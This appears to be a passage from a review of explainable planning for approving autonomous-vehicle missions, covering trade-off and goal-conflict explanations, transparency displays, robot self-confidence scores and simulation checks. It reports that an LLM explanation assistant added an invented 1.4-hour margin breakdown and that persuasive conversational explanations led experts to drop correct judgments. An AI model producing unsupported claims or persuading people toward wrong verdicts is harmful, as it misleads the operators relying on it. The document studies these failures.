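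The set amount determines which alternative the operator sees. Starting from plan B, asking for any reduction in risk produces plan D (75% coverage, 1.5% chance of loss), while asking for a full percentage point produces plan C. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that an alternative too similar to the chosen plan may not help people understand the trade-off, but they leave open how to choose the amount.

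They also tested whether people could tell that a plan did not fit their priorities. Participants recruited online judged routes for a robot that had to carry a package through a building while balancing travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. Each participant received a price for each of these, such as a dollar per second of travel, and judged whether three proposed routes were the best available at those prices. Half the routes were the best available, and the rest came from a planner with different priorities. Everyone saw the route and its figures, and about half the participants also saw explanations with one to three alternatives.

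Among the 99 participants who gave valid answers, the odds of a correct judgment were 3.8 times higher with explanations. Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates it, because odds are not probabilities. Their regression coefficients imply these results for a typical participant and question:

| | Route fits the priorities | Route does not fit |
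|---|---|---|
| Chance of judging correctly, no explanation | 68% | 44% |
| Chance of judging correctly, with explanation | 89% | 75% |
| Confidence (0–4), no explanation | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| Confidence (0–4), with explanation | 3.25 | 3.24 |

Without explanations, participants did slightly worse than chance at judging unsuitable routes, yet they were just as confident as with suitable ones. Explanations helped most with the unsuitable routes, but a typical participant would still miss a quarter of them and would be more confident than without explanations.

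This is good evidence that trade-off explanations can improve judgment, but the task was easier than approving a mission. Participants had exact prices and could use a calculator, whereas the survey operator may not know whether losing the vehicle is as bad as failing to map two areas or three. The figures were also all accurate by the study's standard, but an operator can't assume that an estimated chance of loss is accurate. Finally, no group saw the alternatives without the sentences about them, so a plain table of alternatives might have worked just as well.

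### Adding the operator's alternative and replanning

An operator may ask why the planner did not choose an alternative she has in mind. In the method Krarup and colleagues describe, the software turns her question into a constraint and adds it to the planning problem. The planner solves the new problem, and the software displays the original and new plans for comparison. She can keep adding constraints until she is satisfied with the explanation or one of the new plans.

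*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulator based on VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. The simulated rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites and reach its exit point, and the planner's route takes 20.15 hours. When the researchers imposed a different drilling order, the route took 24.45 hours, so someone who asks "why not drill in this order?" learns that the rover would be 27 minutes late. When they added two places to visit, the route took 21.7 hours, so someone who asks why the plan leaves those places out learns that the rover has time to visit them.

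That second answer makes the method valuable for approval because it can prove the operator right. Krarup and colleagues accept that she may finish the process convinced that her own plan is better than any the planner produced.

However, if the planner searches badly when it has to include her idea, the comparison will use a poor alternative and make the original plan look better than it is. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this with a tool that repeatedly changes the problem and replans to find the most competitive alternative.

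Krarup and colleagues also assume that the planner's model essentially matches the operator's understanding of the available actions, objects, starting state and goal, and that the two differ mainly in constraints and preferences. This assumption fails in the survey example because the planner's model is missing the fishing nets. If the operator asked for a route through that area, the planner could return a shorter plan that is safe according to its model.

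Sometimes the planner returns no plan. Sarwar studies hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge. No algorithm can settle every planning problem for these systems, so a failed search may mean that no plan exists or only that the planner didn't find one. He therefore adds a separate step that tries to prove, within set bounds, that no plan exists. Before she gives up on her idea, an operator should know whether the planner proved this or only failed to find a plan.

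If her alternative consists of several actions that can't all work together, she also needs to know which ones to give up. *RADAR-X* (2020) offers two methods. The software can show her groups of her actions that clash and prompt her to remove one from each, or it can find the largest groups that do work, let her choose one, and build a plan around it. Both methods slow down as her list grows, because ten actions form 1,024 possible groups.

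Such explanations should probably be short. In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), online participants read a dialogue about why a suggested delivery plan was impossible. About 95% of the 39 people in one comparison preferred a concise explanation to a list of possibilities. But this comparison measured preference, and people may prefer a short explanation that leaves out information they need.

### Goals that no plan can meet together

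An operator with a long list of goals may have no particular alternative in mind and may only want to know why the planner can't meet them all. Goal-conflict explanations use two kinds of set to answer this question. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines both formally. Let $G$ be the set of all her goals, and let $\tau(X)$ be the problem of finding a plan that meets every goal in $X$.

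A set $K \subseteq G$ is a minimal conflict if

$$\tau(K) \text{ is unsolvable, but } \tau(K') \text{ is solvable for every } K' \subset K$$

A set $R \subseteq G$ is a minimal correction if

$$\tau(G \setminus R) \text{ is solvable, but } \tau(G \setminus R') \text{ is unsolvable for every } R' \subset R$$

Here $\subset$ means strict subset, and $G \setminus R$ is what remains of $G$ after dropping $R$. A minimal conflict is a group of goals that no plan can meet together, though a plan could meet the rest if any one were dropped. A minimal correction is a group of goals whose removal makes a plan possible, with no goal dropped unnecessarily.

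Fouilhé and colleagues illustrate this with a parent who wants to go shopping (S), cook dinner (C) and take the children to a match (M). Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the parent can't do both. The set {C, M} is a minimal conflict because either activity is possible without the other. {S, C, M} is also impossible, but it isn't minimal because removing the shopping leaves the same conflict. Dropping either C or M makes the remaining two activities possible, so the minimal corrections are {C} and {M}.

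The paper also prints the conflicts as {C} and {M}, which does not match its own definition. Those conflicts would mean that the parent could not cook dinner or get to the match, even with nothing else to do, so the only correction would be to drop both. The accompanying text describes a conflict between the two activities, so the printed set must be a mistake.

When there are several conflicts between goals, a correction has to remove at least one goal from each conflict. Suppose the survey operator wants to map the north, map the south, photograph a wreck and have the vehicle back by six. The wreck is too far away for the vehicle to reach it and return by six. The vehicle could map the north or the south by then, but not both. Without the deadline, it could complete the other three goals.

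| Minimal conflicts | Minimal corrections |
|---|---|
| Wreck, back by six | Back by six |
| North, south, back by six | Wreck and north |
| | Wreck and south |

She can drop the deadline, or keep it and give up the wreck and half of the map. But she can't learn from the sets why the goals conflict. The vehicle might be too slow or its battery too small, and she could do something about the battery. The sets also count each goal as either met or missed, so a plan that returns the vehicle at 6:05 looks no better than one that returns it at midnight. A trade-off explanation would show her the difference.

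In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) built an earlier tool of this kind and tried it on a delivery problem with two trucks and limited fuel. A user who asks why the red truck doesn't avoid a certain road can learn that avoiding it would prevent the truck from delivering two of the packages. They compared the tool with and without such explanations and found the results encouraging, but their six participants were planning researchers from their own group who already knew the method.

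### Asking questions in ordinary language

An operator who has to choose questions from a menu may not find the one she wants. In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, a language model translates her question into a formal one. Separate software works out the conflicts and corrections, and the language model turns the result into a reply.

In a test of the system, 131 people recruited online had 15 minutes to choose among 19 family activities. Each activity was worth between one and three points, and the best possible total was 27. The activities produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. The best choice left out one of the most valuable activities, the parent's drink with friends, probably because only the parent could drive. About half the participants could type questions or pick suggested ones, while the others chose questions from a fixed list and received templated answers.

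| | Conversation | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average value of the best plan (of 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

Participants rated conversation significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier, but the plans' average scores differed by only 0.3 points. That difference is not statistically significant, and the scores varied so much that conversation could have lowered the average by about one point or raised it by nearly two.

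Conversation users seemed to reach good plans in fewer attempts, which Fouilhé and colleagues see as a sign of an advantage. They were no faster overall, though, probably because they spent longer on each attempt. Within the conversation group, people who asked more questions also tended to score higher, perhaps because the answers helped, or perhaps only because more determined people asked more. The template group showed no such link, but the number of questions measured different things in the two groups, because a template question covered one activity while a conversation user could ask whether any other activity would fit.

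Some of the benefit that users felt may have come from the software's suggested questions rather than from conversation. The software had suggested about 62% of the questions in that group, so templates with suggestions might also have seemed more helpful.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either version helped. The researchers do cite an earlier study which found that goal-conflict explanations worked better than none. Participants chose activities and learned which ones the resulting plan would satisfy, but they never saw the plan, so they didn't judge it the way a mission operator does.

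Work on conversational tools for real vehicles is at an earlier stage. *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque et al., 2025) describes a tool whose "task-bot" helps an operator of autonomous underwater vehicles specify a mission, explains the resulting plan, and lets her explore others. This is very close to what the survey operator needs. Lindsay and colleagues call it ongoing work and present an example walkthrough, which shows how an operator would use the tool but not whether it would help her spot a bad plan.

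### Correct plans and explained plans

If a planner is often wrong, explanations may not increase trust much. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people recruited online judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. A classical planner always gave correct plans. Three versions of a planner based on the language model GPT-4o were right half the time: a basic one, one with explanations, and one that revised its plan from a step the participant chose. Participants judged two plans from each planner and rated their trust from 1 to 7.

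After learning how the plans turned out, participants rated their trust in the classical planner at 6.27 on average and in the basic language-model planner at 3.85, a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly change trust, but they seemed to help participants judge the plans, raising the average from 1.52 to 1.76 correct judgments out of two (p = 0.020).

That improvement means very little because the explanations revealed whether each plan was right before participants accepted or rejected it. Participants would read something like "This plan is wrong because the robot misses the steps" needed to move a certain ball, and then decide. With the basic planner, they learned whether the plan was right only after deciding. Surprisingly, even with the explanations, they still got about one judgment in eight wrong. The researchers had also written the explanations by hand, so the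 experiment doesn't show whether a language model can explain its own plans accurately.

The finding about trust is more solid, but it depends on people being able to tell which plans are correct. In this study, participants found out after each plan whether it was correct, and the plans were short enough to check by reading. In the experiment by He and colleagues, where the flaws were harder to see, people trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones. An operator approving a plan in advance gets no feedback on whether it is correct, so we can't assume that her trust will depend on correctness in the same way.

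The planner that revised its plans warrants some caution. Average trust in it rose to 4.45, but participants correctly judged an average of only 1.38 of its two plans. Neither figure differed significantly from the basic planner's. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assumed a revised plan had been corrected, although the same model had produced both versions.

### When a fluent answer supports the wrong advice

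The clearest warning about conversational explanations comes from computer security rather than planning. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 57 people with AI or machine learning experience reviewed 20 alerts about possible attacks on a drone network. Software had classified 14 of the alerts correctly and six wrongly. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third had a dashboard of charts, and a third could question a language model that drew on the same evidence as the dashboard. Everyone made a decision before and after using their tool.

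| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct first judgments kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

People who were right at first but then questioned the language model about a wrong verdict nearly always gave up their correct answer. They also rated conversation as slightly more useful than the dashboard. Their overall accuracy was higher than with no explanation, but the software was right 70% of the time, so someone who accepted every verdict would have done about as well.

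Much of the loss of independent judgment also occurred with the dashboard. The researchers tested for differences across all three groups but did not report a separate test of conversation against the dashboard. With 19 people in each group and widely varying scores, the difference between those two could be due to chance. The difference between conversation and no explanation is much harder to attribute to chance.

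This seems to contradict Sukkerd and colleagues, whose explanations made people better at recognising unsuitable plans. But the robot's explanations included alternatives, which could reveal a better route when the planned one was unsuitable. The security explanations only gave reasons for the software's verdict, even when the verdict was wrong. If an operator suspects that the survey vehicle's return leg runs against a strong current, seeing a different return leg would probably help her, while a well-written paragraph about why the planned one saves battery might only persuade her to drop the objection.

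Nguyen and colleagues suggest making it harder for operators to agree with the software when its confidence is low, though they did not test this. For instance, operators could have to match the software's claim to a trend in the data before they confirm a response. In mission planning, this could mean asking the operator to find the current on the chart herself before she approves the route.

### Whether the explanation gives the planner's real reasons

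A sentence such as "the planner rejected A because the extra coverage wasn't worth the risk" is a claim about how the planner chose. It is accurate for software that finds the best plan under fixed weights, as in Sukkerd and colleagues' method. But many planners examine only a sample of the possible plans. If the planner never examined A, it didn't reject A, and the sentence is false even if every figure in it is right.

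Krarup and colleagues' method works with any planner because it treats the planner as a black box. They acknowledge that, as a result, its explanations can't directly answer questions about how the planner works.

When an operator is deciding whether to approve a plan, the comparison between A and B usually matters more than how the planner chose B. She needs to know that B has 10 points less coverage than A and 4 points less risk, regardless of when the software calculated this. But if the search missed A, it may have missed better plans too, and she should know that before she relies on the recommendation. The software could tell her whether the planner had already evaluated A when she asked about it.

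A language model adds another source of errors. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that their system had interpreted 91 correctly, but they did not measure whether its replies were correct. Ho and colleagues tried to measure this for their lunar rover assistant, which can look up mission documents, read the planner's code and output, and rerun the planner, but can't override it. They tested it on 115 questions of the kind a science team might ask. No operators took part, and another language model scored most of the answers.

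With GPT-5.4 writing the answers, the assistant scored 90.9% for faithfulness, the share of factual claims supported by the planner's output and the documents. Without tools, documents or instructions, the same model scored 26.7%. Even at 90.9%, an answer with ten factual claims would contain about one unsupported claim on average, and the operator could not tell which one from the wording.

Faithfulness was only 65.3% when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers, but this figure is much less reliable. The researchers compared the scoring models' verdicts with their own on 50 answers. Opus, which scored GPT-5.4's answers, agreed with the researchers 87.8% of the time. GPT-5.4, which scored Opus's answers, agreed only half the time, no better than guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show which model was more faithful.

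One of Opus's errors is easy to verify, however. When asked how much margin the plan had under its 24-hour limit, GPT-5.4 gave the correct answer, 3.85 hours. Opus added a breakdown of the margin by stage, including a figure of 1.4 hours that no tool had produced. Such a precise number would look like careful analysis to most operators.

The assistant was consistent when asked for a single fact or a new run of the planner, but much less so when asked how or why. The planner chooses candidate drilling sites by adding weighted scores for expected ice and uncertainty. When asked in different ways how the planner balanced the two, the assistant sometimes gave the right formula and sometimes claimed that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. A scientist who believed the second answer could approve the sites without realising that the planner had favoured some of them because so little was known about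 the ice there.

Unfaithful answers tended to be about features that engineers had built into the planner but the retrieved documents did not explain. One was tacking, in which the rover zigzags because its cameras can't see well when it drives directly towards or away from the Sun. This is the kind of odd-looking route an operator would ask about. Better documentation should help, and Ho and colleagues also suggest working through such topics with the science team.

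Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the planner's model is wrong. Suppose an old chart shows a ridge across a channel that is clear, and the operator asks why the vehicle doesn't go that way. The planner replans and finds no route through the channel, the language model reports this accurately, and the operator accepts a longer and riskier mission. If the explanation had cited the chart and its date, she might have questioned the chart.

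The explanation could therefore link each claim to the planner's output or the data behind it, so the operator can check the claims her decision depends on. She could then trace the missing ridge to an old chart, and she would find no source for the invented 1.4 hours.

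## Showing predicted outcomes and the machine's own confidence

Besides knowing why the planner prefers plan B, the survey operator wants to know when the vehicle will be back, how much battery it will have left, and how far off those predictions could be. Planning software can display these forecasts. Some of it also computes a self-assessment, an estimate, before the vehicle acts, of how likely the software is to succeed.

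### Three levels of transparency

Several experiments on such displays use the same scheme for deciding what to show. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published it in 2014 as the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, and Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, review the work that followed. The model has three levels. Applied to plan B, with invented details, they might look like this:

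| Level | The operator's question | On the planning display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does the planner intend? | The route, the tasks and their timing |
| 2 | Why? | The 3% limit on loss rules out plan A, and the route bends to avoid the shipping lane |
| 3 | What does it expect to happen? | Back at 5:40 with 15% of the battery left, 85% of the area mapped, 2% chance of loss |
| 3, with uncertainty | How far out could that be? | Back between 5:20 and 6:10, because the current is poorly known |

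The last row could change the decision. A forecast of 5:40 suggests the vehicle will easily meet its six o'clock deadline, but the range shows it may not.

The levels are independent, so a designer can leave one out. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues note in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result, and that reading the reasons could cause a harmful delay. But Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues argue that reasons let people correct the planner. If the display shows that the route avoids an area because of a naval exercise, an operator who knows the navy has cancelled the exercise can tell the planner to ignore that constraint.

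### Airline pilots and a diversion planner

Sadler and colleagues tested a NASA planner that recommends where to land an aircraft that can't reach its destination. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with over 10,000 flight hours, acted as ground operators. Each worked through six scenarios under time pressure, finding landing sites for six aircraft per scenario.

The basic display showed the recommended airport and runway. A second added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, and a third added both that figure and the reasons for it. Pilots could open the underlying weather reports and charts with all three displays. For half the aircraft, the best option had an 80–100% chance of success. For the other half, the best option had a 40–65% chance, and the planner calculated that every alternative was worse.

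Pilots' stated trust rose significantly with transparency and was highest when they saw the reasons. They checked the weather report or chart behind a recommendation more than 60% of the time with the basic display, but only 28–44% of the time with the other two. They also looked at other airports less often, but only when the displayed risk was low.

| How often pilots looked at other airports | Recommendation only | Chance of success added | Reasons also added |
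|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Nearly all of this change came with the percentage. Adding the reasons made hardly any difference to what pilots did.

The paper's abstract reports that pilots also agreed with the planner more as transparency increased, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Agreement was already between 73% and 95%, which left little room for an increase. The results section reports that agreement rose with risk, but the discussion reports that it fell. The number of pilots who accepted every recommendation is consistent with the discussion.

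A bigger problem is that the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Every recommendation was the best available by the planner's own calculation, so no pilot had a bad one to reject. Pilots saved time by checking less, but if the percentage had been wrong, they would have lost the step most likely to expose the error.

When the displayed risk was high, pilots seemed to believe the estimate but doubt that the planner had found the best airport. Sadler and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact and call for more research. The doubt seems sensible, and a contrastive explanation would address it better than more detail about the recommended airport. When asked afterwards how the planner should decide, one pilot described almost exactly the method it already used, so the display had evidently not made that method clear.

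*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, reports a later NASA trial in which four dispatchers and two pilots had a table of the factors behind each recommendation, weights they could change, and electronic checklists. On a nine-point scale, their average confidence that their own diversions were appropriate rose from 6.33 without these features to 7.83 with them (p = 0.01). Their willingness to rely on the planner without hesitation rose only slightly, from 5.17 to 5.67. Similarly, in the MIT drone experiment, people who could adjust the planner's goals felt surer of themselves but no more satisfied with its plans. The NASA ratings don't show whether the diversions were any better, and because the features were added together, the ratings can't show which one raised confidence.

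### Better decisions with and without more trust

A display can help operators even if they don't report trusting the planner more. In *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design*, Schmitt, Roth and colleagues applied the three levels to software that helps a helicopter pilot plan for several vehicles. The planner is "mixed-initiative", meaning either the pilot or the software can propose a change. Situation awareness and performance improved, but the questionnaires could not confirm any change in trust. If that result holds up, measuring only trust would have missed the display's benefits.

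The most direct evidence on correct acceptance comes from an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues summarise. College students chose between plans for a group of unmanned vehicles defending a base. Software recommended a plan each time, sometimes wrongly. Students accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones most accurately when they saw all three levels, including uncertainty. They also trusted the software more, took no longer and reported no extra workload.

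A second experiment, by Stowers and colleagues, separated uncertainty from the rest of the forecast. Participants again performed best when everything was displayed, but they took significantly longer to decide. Both experiments used students in a simulation. The review, which covers its authors' own research programmes, doesn't give the size of either improvement.

In another study in the review, people monitored a robot carrying supplies for an infantry squad. Forecasts helped them understand and predict what the robot would do, and raised their trust, but showing the robot's uncertainty as well made no further difference. Perhaps uncertainty matters more to someone choosing between plans, such as an operator approving a mission, than to someone following a robot's progress.

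### How much to put on the screen

*The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015) reports two Army experiments, each with 60 people aged about 21 on average. Participants guided a team of soldiers through a city, choosing one of three routes at each of ten stops. They had to finish with some of the soldiers' energy left. The second experiment added a robot, whose battery and fuel also had to last.

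One group saw only routes coloured red, yellow or green by difficulty. Another also saw the exact cost of each route in text and a bar graph. The third group saw all of this plus a graph of forecast resource use for the rest of the mission.

| | Colours only | Costs added | Forecast also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total decision time, soldiers only | 85 s | 103 s | 103 s |
| Total decision time, soldiers and robot | 92 s | 158 s | 183 s |
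| Missions failed, soldiers and robot (of 20) | 12 | 5 | 3 |

Everyone succeeded in the first experiment. In the second, failures fell sharply once people could see what each route would cost. They fell further, from five to three, after the forecast was added, but that drop could easily be chance. Most participants didn't find the forecast useful, and Wright and colleagues suspect they gave people too little training in how to use it. The forecast was also crude, since it assumed that every remaining stretch would cost the same as the one on screen.

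In both experiments, how much participants trusted automation beforehand predicted their trust, although Wright and colleagues had expected more information to raise it. They also argue that the longer decision times don't prove overload, because the people who took longer generally managed the robot better. That argument is reasonable for planning before a mission, when another 90 seconds makes almost no difference.

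More information did not correct participants' priorities, however. The instructions ranked no resource above another, yet participants were so careful with the soldiers' energy that they used about 82 of the 95 units allowed, while a third of them let the robot run short. Soldier energy use was nearly the same with all three displays.

The third line of Army research in Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues' review gives more reason for caution. It tested RoboLeader, software that recommends route changes for a convoy. Participants saw either the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a reason such as dense fog ahead, or the recommendation with both the reason and the age of the report behind it. Adding only the reason made people less complacent and improved their choices. People who also saw the report's age did about as badly as those who got no reason, and both of these groups reported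 more trust than the group that performed best.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues reply that the particular detail shown caused the problem. An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared or thickened, and clearer information might not have this effect. They also suggest adjusting the amount of reasoning shown to suit each person. In a follow-up in which participants knew more about both routes, extra reasoning mainly hurt those who were already prone to complacency. The fog result is awkward for the survey operator, because she may need to know how old a chart is. She would probably also need guidance on what the chart's age implies, such as how fast that stretch of seabed tends to change.

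Transparent displays can also burden experienced pilots. For *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report from November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 Army aviators juggle several tasks while automation took over some of the tasks. Workload increased when displays showed what the automation was doing and why (p = 0.002). Pilots understood and predicted the situation better without these displays (p = 0.005), and trust didn't change significantly. Letting pilots choose when to hand over a task did improve trust. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the details by default and showing them on demand or in selected phases of flight.

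That advice suits a busy cockpit better than a planning desk. On-demand detail also helps only if people ask for it, and the students who planned their courses with RADAR hardly ever opened its explanations. A sensible compromise for plan approval might be to always show the forecast and its uncertainty, and put the longer reasons one click away.

### Computing a confidence value

A planner can assess itself before a mission by simulating its plan many times under varying currents, sensor errors and other uncertain conditions, then comparing the spread of results with what the operator requires. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) uses a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which considers five factors: whether the software has interpreted the task correctly, how good its model is, whether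 that model is valid for the task, what outcome is expected, and how well the software has performed in the past. A full assessment should also cover the solver, because a search that stopped early can return a poor plan with predictable results.

Their experiment used only the expected outcome. A simulated robot crossed a grid to reach a goal, earning 100 points for arriving and losing 1 for each move and 100 for falling into a crater. Before each task, the software ran 100 simulations. If $r$ is the total reward from a run, $p(r)$ its probability and $R_{min}$ the lowest reward the user would accept, the paper defines

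$$q = \frac{\int_{R_{min}}^{\infty} r\,p(r)\,dr}{\int_{-\infty}^{R_{min}} r\,p(r)\,dr} \qquad\qquad OA = \frac{2}{1+e^{q}} - 1$$

The numerator of $q$ adds up the acceptable results, weighted by probability, and the denominator does the same for the unacceptable ones. The second formula turns $q$ into an outcome assessment, $OA$, which should run from −1 to 1. The software then converts $OA$ into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good".

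Suppose the robot reaches the goal after 30 moves in 90 of the 100 simulations, scoring 70 points each time, and falls into a crater after 20 moves in the other 10, scoring −120 points each time. With $R_{min} = 0$, as in the experiment, the numerator of $q$ is 0.9 × 70 = 63 and the denominator is 0.1 × (−120) = −12. So $q$ is −5.25 and $OA$ is 0.99, or "very good".

The printed formula fails for a bad robot because it can never produce the labels "bad" or "very bad". With $R_{min}$ at zero, the numerator can't be negative and the denominator can't be positive, so $q$ is never above zero and $OA$ is never below it. Yet participants saw those labels on reports that the software had calculated, so the software presumably used a different formula.

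One fix is to measure how far each run is from the requirement. Let $U$ be the average amount by which runs exceed $R_{min}$ and $L$ the average amount by which they fall short, with each average taken over all runs and counting zero for those that don't exceed or fall short, respectively. The score $(U-L)/(U+L)$ can then take any value from −1 to 1.

| Simulations that reach the goal (of 100) | Score from the printed formula | Score from the repaired formula |
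|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.99, very good | 0.68, good |
| 40 | 0.19, fair | −0.44, bad |
| 10 | 0.03, fair | −0.88, very bad |

The score depends on the requirement as much as on the plan. Suppose ten simulations of a survey plan map 95, 92, 90, 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 78 and 65% of the area, an average of 85%. If the operator needs at least 80%, $U$ is 6.7, $L$ is 1.7, and the repaired score is 0.60, or "good". If she needs 90%, the same runs give −0.78, or "very bad". An operator who sees the label without the requirement can't tell what the confidence refers to.

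### People who followed the robot's report

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online. Each guided the robot to its goal and could switch at any time between driving it by hand and letting it drive itself. Participants saw no self-assessment during some tasks. During the others, a sentence above the map stated the robot's confidence. Some participants saw a confidence label based on the simulations, while the rest saw one picked at random.

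Teams failed significantly less often with a calculated report than with none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report a Cramér's V (a measure of association) of 0.22, but their test result implies a value of about 0.15, which is fairly small. They also treated each task as independent although each person did about eight, so the evidence is weaker than the tiny p-value suggests.

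Stated trust rose slightly with the calculated reports, but not significantly. The clearest effect was on reliance. People let the robot drive more when it reported high confidence and took over more when it reported low confidence. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate, so some handed control to the robot based on a random report.

Conlon and colleagues suggest that their trust questionnaire missed part of the effect because participants may have answered it about the robot's driving and ignored its ability to assess itself. That is plausible, since a robot can drive badly and still predict its failures correctly. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues similarly argue for showing uncertainty, because users can come to trust software to recognise its limits if it shows when it is unsure, even if it isn't very reliable. But this works only if the reports are accurate, and participants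 who received random ones often did not act as if they had noticed.

The benefit also depended on participants being able to steer the robot by hand, which the survey operator can't do after launch. However, participants abandoned more tasks when they saw a self-assessment, which is the result closest to deciding whether to approve a plan in advance.

### Confidence from a faulty model

A self-assessment inherits the errors of the model it runs on, such as the omission of a current. Running 10,000 simulations instead of 100 would make the forecast look more precise but no more accurate. The framework's question about model validity is meant to catch such errors, but the experiment didn't test it. It's also the hardest part to compute, because the software has to detect something its model doesn't contain.

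The robot experiment may have had the same problem. According to the paper, the simulations followed the robot's normal driving policy, but some participants had a robot that picked its moves at random about half the time. If the software calculated that robot's reports the same way, those reports described a much better driver than the one on the screen.

Even with a perfect model, 100 simulations are too few to estimate the risk of rare disasters reliably. If plan B has a 2% chance of losing the vehicle, 100 runs have a 13% chance of showing no losses. For plan C, with a 1% chance of loss, that rises to 37%. Telling the two plans apart reliably would take a few thousand runs of each.

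An estimate made before launch can also go out of date. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen quickly in longer or more complex tasks. They propose updating the estimate as the robot works, but this helps an operator only while she is in contact with the robot.

### Words and numbers for uncertainty

One operator may read "likely" as 60% and another as 90%, and both could approve the same plan because of it. The robot's confidence labels can be misread in the same way. Conlon and colleagues define "fair" confidence as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, but an operator might take it as mild approval. Participants read the definitions and took a quiz before they started, which a busy operator may not have done.

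Vague words matter most when a decision depends on a particular number. Participants in that experiment started each task with five bonus points and lost all five if they failed or three if they gave up. Someone who could only launch or cancel, like the survey operator, should therefore have cancelled when the chance of failure was above 60%. An operator who sees only the word "bad" can't tell whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

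Numbers are clearer only if people know what they measure. The percentage on the NASA display was the chance of landing at the first attempt, and in most other cases the pilot would presumably go around and try again. A pilot who mistook it for the chance of ever landing safely would think 55% catastrophic. Similarly, a "95% chance of success" for the survey vehicle could mean that it returns, that it maps enough of the seabed, or both.

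Brandt and colleagues replaced some of the planner's internal scores with quantities people already use. For a medical emergency, their display recommended Cheyenne and showed a trauma centre 3 nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was further from the runway. A dispatcher can check these distances on a map, which she can't do with an internal score.

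None of these experiments directly compared words with numbers, so the best wording for a mission plan is still partly guesswork. For plan B, the display could state that the vehicle came back in 98 of 100 simulated runs and that every run assumed still water. An operator who knows about the current would then have a reason to doubt that return rate.

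## Checking a plan by simulation, formal verification and expert review

An operator who doubts the planner's forecast can check the plan before she approves it. She can run the exact commands in a simulator, use software to prove that the plan obeys certain rules, or ask people who know the vehicle and the terrain to review it.

| Check | What it needs | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
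| Simulation | The commands, a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the conditions to try | What the model predicts in those conditions | Conditions nobody tried, and errors in the model |
| Formal verification | A simplified model, and rules written in logic | That nothing the model allows can break a rule | Rules nobody wrote, and anything left out of the model |
| Expert review | The plan, the evidence behind it and the reviewers' experience | Whether the plan makes sense for this mission | Hazards that don't show in the evidence, and slips in long, tedious detail |

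### Running the commands in a simulator

A simulation used as a release check tests whether a plan's commands keep the vehicle's state within limits. This is narrower than a planner's self-assessment, in which the planner simulates its own plan to estimate the odds of success. Engineers load the commands that will go to the vehicle into a simulator, which starts from the vehicle's current position, charge and settings. The simulator applies each command in turn and calculates the resulting state. If any state falls outside the limits, the engineers hold the commands back.

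Simulation works well for catching mistakes in the commands. Suppose the survey operator wants the vehicle to run at a depth of 50 feet and the planner writes 50 metres. If the seabed is 40 metres down, the simulated vehicle hits it, and she can correct the file in a minute. But the simulated vehicle would pass straight through the fishing nets, because they aren't on the simulation's map. A digital twin, a simulation built to match one particular vehicle, can reduce errors in how that vehicle is modelled, but it would still leave out any hazard that nobody has charted.

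NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) also has a physical replica of the Perseverance rover on Earth. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a period when the replica couldn't drive because engineers had removed some of its wheel motors for endurance tests. As a result, they couldn't finish testing new driving software before it was due to go into use on Mars. They concentrated on testing the changes that couldn't be switched off, and kept the other new features disabled on Perseverance until they had tested those too. An operator could likewise cut any leg of a mission plan that the simulator can't reproduce.

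The endurance tests also showed that Perseverance had been using its brakes much more on Mars than the engineers' model assumed. A wrong model can also make a check too strict. When Perseverance landed, its software would not drive it up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on the worst performance of a test rover on pure sand dunes. For two months in 2024, steeper ground and denser rocks ruled out autonomous driving. Engineers later changed limits like this one after simulating drives under many random variations.

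### Proving that a plan obeys a rule

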